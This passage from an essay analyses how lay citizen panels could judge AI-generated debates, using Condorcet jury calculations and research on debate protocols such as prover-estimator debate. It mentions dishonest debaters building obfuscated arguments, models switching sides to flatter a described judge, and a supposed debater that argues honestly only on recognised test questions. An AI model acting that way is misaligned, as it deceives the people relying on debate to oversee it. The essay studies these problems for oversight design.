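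The public then has no stable majority view for a panel to find. In the gambler example, at least 12% of people would change sides depending on which debate they read, and their votes decide which side has the majority. This differs from an evenly divided public, where everyone would have a firm view, half always in favour of helping and half always opposed, whatever the debaters said.

A view can be counted as considered only if it persists across a range of debates that both sides accept as fair. This standard is more practical than looking for the considered view in an ideal debate, which would include every relevant argument and give each its proper weight. To run an ideal debate, the organisers would need to know how much weight each argument deserves, which is much of what they wanted the panel to decide. Some questions would have no view that meets the practical standard, and a single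 vote after a single debate cannot show whether the panel's question is one of them.

### Debates on subjective questions

There is little evidence on how stable such verdicts are, and none of it comes from people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates on 145 questions without agreed answers, including moral dilemmas and opinion questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate, and the researchers told it to be objective.

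The judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever was debating. In simultaneous debates, where each debater makes its statement before seeing the other's for that round, the researchers collected 24 verdicts on each question, with the debaters taking both sides and the arguments appearing in both orders. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts agreed. In sequential debates, where the second debater can respond at once, 85.9% agreed, with 12 verdicts per question. If agreement means the share of verdicts on the more common side, a judge tossing a coin would have averaged about 58% in the simultaneous debates and 61% in the sequential ones.

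A judge can also be consistent by ignoring the debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Agreement was lower, at 77.7% over eight verdicts, when a single adviser argued for one side, which suggests that the judge was easier to persuade when no one argued the other side. The choice of questions may also have raised agreement. The researchers started with 300 questions and dropped any on which one of the debating models changed its answer after a rewording, which probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas.

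Features of a debate unrelated to the question still affected the result. In sequential debates, the judge favoured whichever model spoke second in all but one pairing. The choice of debater also mattered, as o3 had a win rate above 0.7 in simultaneous debates. A developer who used the strongest model on one side and a weaker one on the other could shift the verdict without either model saying anything false.

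The experiment also shows how hard it is to define a good debate. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had chosen before the debates, which the researchers treated as their belief. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments without being told who had made them or why, it rated those against a model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Organisers who selected the best-argued debates might therefore show their panels different transcripts from those who selected the most persuasive ones.

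In some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as a person likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose its side. The actual judge had no such personality. The models often switched to the side the described judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. A debater that knows what the public already thinks might likewise choose the popular side because it is popular, so a debater's choice of side is poor evidence of which side has the better case.

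These figures can't replace the eight points in the calculation, because they describe how often one model changed its verdict, while the calculation requires the share of citizens who would change theirs. People may well be less consistent. In the later science experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate swayed the human judges more than it swayed most of the AI judges. Being easier to persuade helps people correct mistakes when there is a right answer, but without one it could make the verdict depend more on which debate they happened to see.

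### Representative, legitimate or right

From a vote of 71 to 30, the organisers can estimate what the public would think after reading the same transcript. About 70% of the panel favoured helping the gambler, with a margin of error of about nine points, so a majority of the public would almost certainly favour it too. If opinion varies by eight points between debates, the margin of error for the average over good debates is about 18 points. Even then, most of the public would probably favour helping on average, though not after every debate.

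The claim that the panel is representative is therefore a real finding, and for some purposes it is the one that matters. A developer that wants its AI system to behave in ways informed citizens would accept has learned something useful, which it could not have learned from its own staff's opinions or from a poll of people who had not read the debate.

However, a larger panel reflects public opinion more accurately whatever that opinion is. If 70% of citizens would approve of a cruel policy after a debate, a larger panel would report their approval more accurately, but the policy would be just as cruel. If there is a moral truth, a panel could match public opinion perfectly and still be wrong, and if there is none, the majority has no correct verdict to reach. In Condorcet's formula, p would have to be the probability that a juror sides with the public, and a high M(n) would mean only that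 the panel probably does too.

The vote may also give people a reason to accept the decision. Every citizen had the same chance of serving, the jury heard both sides, and no company executive or single judge imposed their own values. The 30 jurors who voted to refuse could accept the outcome for these reasons without concluding that they were wrong.

But a decision can be fair without being correct, as when it is made by coin toss. A lay panel is also only partly fair, because a lottery chooses the jurors but not the debate transcript they judge. If another equally fair debate would have reversed the majority, citizens on the losing side can reasonably ask who chose the transcript that the panel judged.

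## Procedures that bring a panel closer to the conditions

Organisers can answer that complaint and make the panel more accurate by holding several debates on the same question. Other procedures involve the jurors or how their votes are counted. Each helps with one of the theorem's conditions and leaves others unchanged.

### Separate debates

If the organisers hold several debates and give each juror only one to read, a bad transcript misleads only the jurors who read it. This takes little extra work, since AI systems write the debates and nobody has to read more than before.

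In the 80/20 example, a transcript has q = 0.7 with probability 0.8 and q = 0.3 otherwise. Take 99 jurors, and suppose for now that whether one debate misleads has no bearing on whether another does. If all 99 read the same transcript, the majority is right 80% of the time. The organisers could instead form nine panels of eleven, each with its own debate. Each panel is right with probability 0.753, and the panels err independently, so Condorcet's formula applies with panels in place of voters:

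Σ C(9, k) · 0.753^k · 0.247^(9 − k) ≈ 0.95, taken over k = 5 to 9.

Counting all 99 votes together also gives about 95%. If every juror reads a different debate, the votes are fully independent with p = 0.62, and the majority is right 99% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic if the debates have faults in common. The public may hold a misconception that no debate dispels, or the debaters may be copies of one model that always misses the same flaw. Suppose that such shared faults cause half of the misleading transcripts. To keep the total at 20%, let one question in ten produce a misleading transcript every time, and let each debate on the remaining questions mislead with probability 1/9. On those remaining questions, a juror with a separate debate is right with probability

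8/9 × 0.7 + 1/9 × 0.3 = 0.656,

and a large number of such jurors is almost certain to be right. On the other tenth of questions the majority is almost always wrong. The ceiling is therefore about 90%, however many debates the organisers hold.

| Debates | Jurors per debate | Accuracy with no shared faults | Accuracy if half the faults are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 33 | 89% | 87% |
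| 9 | 11 | 95% | 89% |
| 33 | 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% | 90% |

Nine debates achieve most of the possible gain in either case.

Shared faults also change how strong the evidence from the nine verdicts is. If no faults were shared and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that nine unanimous panels were right would be more than 20,000 to 1. If half the faults are shared, those odds are only about 3.4 to 1, and a seven-to-two split is better evidence, at about 20 to 1. A fault present in every debate usually misleads at least eight of the nine panels, so two dissenting panels suggest there is no such fault.

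Giving each juror a separate debate can make a panel less accurate. On a question where 60% of possible debates would mislead, a panel of 99 that reads one transcript is right 40% of the time, because it sometimes gets a debate that doesn't mislead. If each juror reads a different debate, the panel is right only 21% of the time. With separate debates, jurors don't need to beat chance on every transcript, but they do need to beat it on each question, averaged over the possible debates.

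### Debaters from different developers

Using models from several developers is an obvious way to reduce shared faults. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a similar problem in research by AI agents, whose results have correlated uncertainties because the agents share weights, training processes and data. It warns that misjudging these correlations could lead to a catastrophically flawed conclusion even if no piece of evidence is wrong.

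Changing developers cannot correct the public's misconceptions. If half of the shared faults came from the models and half from the public, and if models from different developers had no faults in common, the ceiling would rise from 90% to 95%. The second assumption is doubtful because Kohli's AI judges from different developers shared nearly as many mistakes as those from the same developer, and debaters may be no more varied.

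Organisers should change the model from one debate to the next, but each debate should still match two copies of the same model. When asked about one of his own debate protocols, Geoffrey Irving said its guarantee would fail if one debater were a stronger or very different model, because that debater could make arguments its opponent could not answer.

### Independent evidence within a debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). In such an argument, a dishonest debater divides an easy question into hard claims, one of which is false, and nobody can find out which. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a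 factor. The opponent can use a quick test to learn that this is false for at least one range, but finding the factor could take longer than anyone has.

In the new protocol, the prover divides a claim into parts and the estimator estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim a person can judge. The estimator never has to find the false part. If one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover has no reliable way to gain by disputing those probabilities.

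This restricts honest provers to stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts do not become a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ = 4. A proof with 50 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 50.

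One way to make an argument stable is to give several independent pieces of evidence for each claim that people judge, and to accept what most of the pieces indicate. This applies Condorcet's reasoning to evidence instead of voters, and it needs the same independence condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that nobody can verify this independence by asking the human judges more questions, because that requires some other knowledge of how the evidence came about. In a shorter account, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent, and leave the question open.

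A mistake about independence would be serious here because hidden correlations could lead the organisers to accept a false answer if they rely on a majority of the evidence to create stability. Normally, an unstable argument only leads the protocol to reject an answer that may be true. The protocol also has practical problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reading tasks and matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but training did not produce the results the theory predicts.

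A lay panel could use the idea without the full protocol. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that honest debaters in her own experiments with people might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Organisers could tell debaters to offer several such lines, though jurors would then have to notice when, for example, three news reports all depend on one study.

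### Diverse jurors

Drawing jurors by lot already makes their votes independent once the transcript is fixed, so diversity can help only by changing q.

Suppose, as before, that the public consists of three equal groups. Each transcript has a 20% chance of misleading any given group, in which case 30% of its members vote correctly instead of 70%. A large panel drawn from a single group is right 80% of the time. If the groups are misled independently, a large panel drawn equally from all three is wrong only when a transcript misleads at least two of them, so it is right about 90% of the time. A panel of 99 is right 87% of the time, because the vote is often as close as 57% to 43%. If the same transcripts mislead all three groups, the mixed panel does no better than a panel drawn from one group.

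How much it helps to have panel members with different backgrounds depends on why an argument misleads. They tend to make different errors when the argument relies on a false claim that some of them can recognise. Nurses will notice a mistake about hospitals, for example, and bank clerks will notice one about pensions. Different backgrounds help much less when the argument exploits limited attention or a moral blind spot. Nurses and bank clerks may both miss a mistake in the middle of a long calculation.

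Organisers could look for more variety by recruiting in several countries. That is reasonable for a factual question, but on a question of value the panel would no longer represent the public whose values it was supposed to express.

### Weighting votes

A majority vote counts every juror equally, although some are better judges than others. If votes are independent, the most accurate rule gives a juror with competence p the weight

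log[p/(1 − p)]

and chooses the answer with the larger total. Since each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by p/(1 − p), taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A juror who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that a vote for one answer counts for the other.

Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) give an example in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* with five voters, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. Under the optimal rule, the best voter's weight of 2.2 is more than the other four weights combined, so the group always follows that voter and is right 90% of the time. The weights do not have to be exact. Abramowitz and colleagues also consider a chair who is right only 60% of the time and weights each voter by how often the two of them would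 agree. The chair's weights are far too small, but they put the voters in the right order, and the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

The formula fails when votes are not independent. Suppose three jurors, each right 70% of the time, always vote alike, and a fourth is right 85% of the time. The formula counts the three jurors' shared opinion three times, giving it a combined weight of 2.5 against 1.7 for the fourth juror. The weighted vote therefore follows the three and is right 70% of the time.

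Organisers usually do not know how competent each juror is, but they can ask how confident each one feels and use the answer as a partial substitute. In the science debates that Carro and colleagues ran, 28% of the judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, and 75% of these were right. It follows that the rest were right about 56% of the time. By the formula, a very confident juror's vote should count about four and a half times as much as a less confident juror's. If votes were independent, this weighting would help as much as adding 60% more jurors.

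Taking jurors' confidence ratings literally would give some votes too much weight, though. A juror who reports 95% confidence would get a weight of 2.9, but the record of very confident jurors justifies only 1.1. Organisers would first have to learn how accurate jurors are at each level of confidence on that kind of question. Calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, also depends on the procedure. Julian Michael reported in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that human judges were better calibrated after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

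Weighting votes by confidence can overturn a wrong majority, but only if the jurors who see through a misleading transcript are more confident than those it fools. If 40% of jurors are right, their average weight must be more than one and a half times that of the others. A persuasive falsehood could easily make the fooled jurors more confident instead. On a question of value, a juror who knows that votes are weighted by confidence also has a reason to exaggerate theirs.

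### Test questions

Organisers can measure competence more directly by including debates on questions whose answers they know, without telling the jurors which ones. If 10 out of 50 test transcripts mislead most of their readers, the estimated ceiling is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 400 test transcripts.

Test questions are less useful for rating individual jurors. Someone who is right 60% of the time will typically score four to eight on a ten-question test, so a test that short can identify a juror who is not paying attention but cannot tell a 60% juror from a 70% one. *Can we trust the judge?* suggests getting more information from each debate by treating every smaller claim in it as a separate trial and recording the judge's accuracy and confidence on each. This requires the organisers to know which smaller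 claims are true.

The results may not carry over to other subjects. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking two things before using debate on a new kind of question: whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critique instead of trusting it. Nobody can make the first check on a question of value, because there is no agreed answer to score the critic and the judge against. Moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, like the one about stealing a neighbour's pension, are too easy to serve as a substitute test. The debaters might also behave differently, since a model that recognised the test debates could argue honestly in those and less honestly in the rest.

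Test results are most useful for the factual parts of a question, which organisers can put to a separate vote. In the gambler's case, jurors could first decide whether the man understands the risk. That question has a correct answer, so the organisers could test the panel on similar cases where they already know whether the person understood the risk. They could also hold nine debates on the question, or give it to a different panel.

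The jurors who vote on the evaluative part could then answer it twice, once assuming he understands the risk and once assuming he does not. This keeps a factual error out of their value judgements, and if new evidence overturns the factual verdict, the organisers already have the panel's answer for the other case.

### Discussion before a secret ballot

Organisers might forbid discussion to keep votes independent, but discussion can also make jurors more competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a sharing of sources, which gives each person a wider basis for judgement and makes the group less varied. How much people gain depends on how much their sources differed beforehand. Jurors who have read the same transcript can offer each other only what they already knew and what they noticed in it.

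That may be enough to correct a misleading transcript. Suppose that 45% of the public would judge a transcript correctly on their own. If 99 jurors vote without discussion, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Suppose also that in 60% of discussions someone points out the flaw and q rises from 0.45 to 0.65, while in the other 40% someone repeats the bad argument persuasively and q falls to 0.35. If all 99 jurors share one discussion, the majority is right 60% of the time. If the organisers split them into nine rooms of eleven and count each room's majority as one vote, the panel is right 67% of the time, because a bad discussion affects only one room. Small rooms also help because, as the Encyclopedia notes, some bodies are too large to deliberate successfully.

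Real discussions may not help this much. When Carro and colleagues had human judges discuss debates in short online chats, accuracy did not change. Their AI panels show how discussion can do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, minority judges gave in 53.8% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

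In panels of seven copies, the AI judges followed the majority rather than the better arguments. Minority judges with the true background belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with varied personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so minority judges were more likely to adopt the correct answer than to abandon it. People may behave differently, but the results are a reason to let jurors talk without requiring them to agree, and to hold the secret ballot afterwards. Another ballot before the discussion would show the organisers what the discussion had changed.

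### Voting against one's own judgement

Jurors who vote in secret may still vote against the answer they believe. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that even people who want only a correct verdict may have reason to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a jury of nine. A juror who believes the defendant guilty reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. In that case four competent people believe the defendant innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine jurors believe the defendant guilty and reason this way, they acquit unanimously.

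A tie among the other jurors can be a reason to change one's vote when jurors recognise one answer more reliably than the other. Suppose nine jurors vote independently on whether the gambler understands the risk, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If he understands it, each juror has a 90% chance of seeing that he does, but if he does not, each has only a 60% chance of noticing. A four-to-four split among the other eight would be very surprising if he understood. A juror who thinks he does, and who imagines such a split, should therefore conclude that he does not, with odds of about 22 to 1. If jurors were equally good at recognising both answers, the four votes on each side would cancel out and the juror should follow their own impression.

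The organisers can remove this incentive by changing the voting rule so that the panel finds that he understands the risk only if at least seven of the nine jurors think so. A juror's vote then matters only when six of the other eight vote for that finding and two vote against it, and in that case voting honestly is the best choice. The new rule is also more accurate, at 96% compared with 87% for a simple majority of honest voters. But to choose it, the organisers have to know how often jurors make each kind of mistake, which they could learn only from test questions.

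There are other reasons not to worry much about strategic jurors. The Encyclopedia points out that insincere voting by everyone is no more stable than honest voting, because a juror's reasoning for voting insincerely assumes that her colleagues are honest. Many people would not think of voting insincerely, and discussion before the vote can make it less likely. On a large panel, as in an election, a juror's wish to be sincere may also outweigh the tiny chance that her vote decides the result.

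That last reply is weaker when the jurors are divided into panels that each judge a separate debate. On a single panel of 99 that reads one transcript with q = 0.7, a juror casts the deciding vote about once in 64,000 debates. With nine panels of eleven, the chance is a little under 1%. Dividing the jurors protects the verdict from a single bad transcript, but it also gives each juror more reason to consider how the others will vote.
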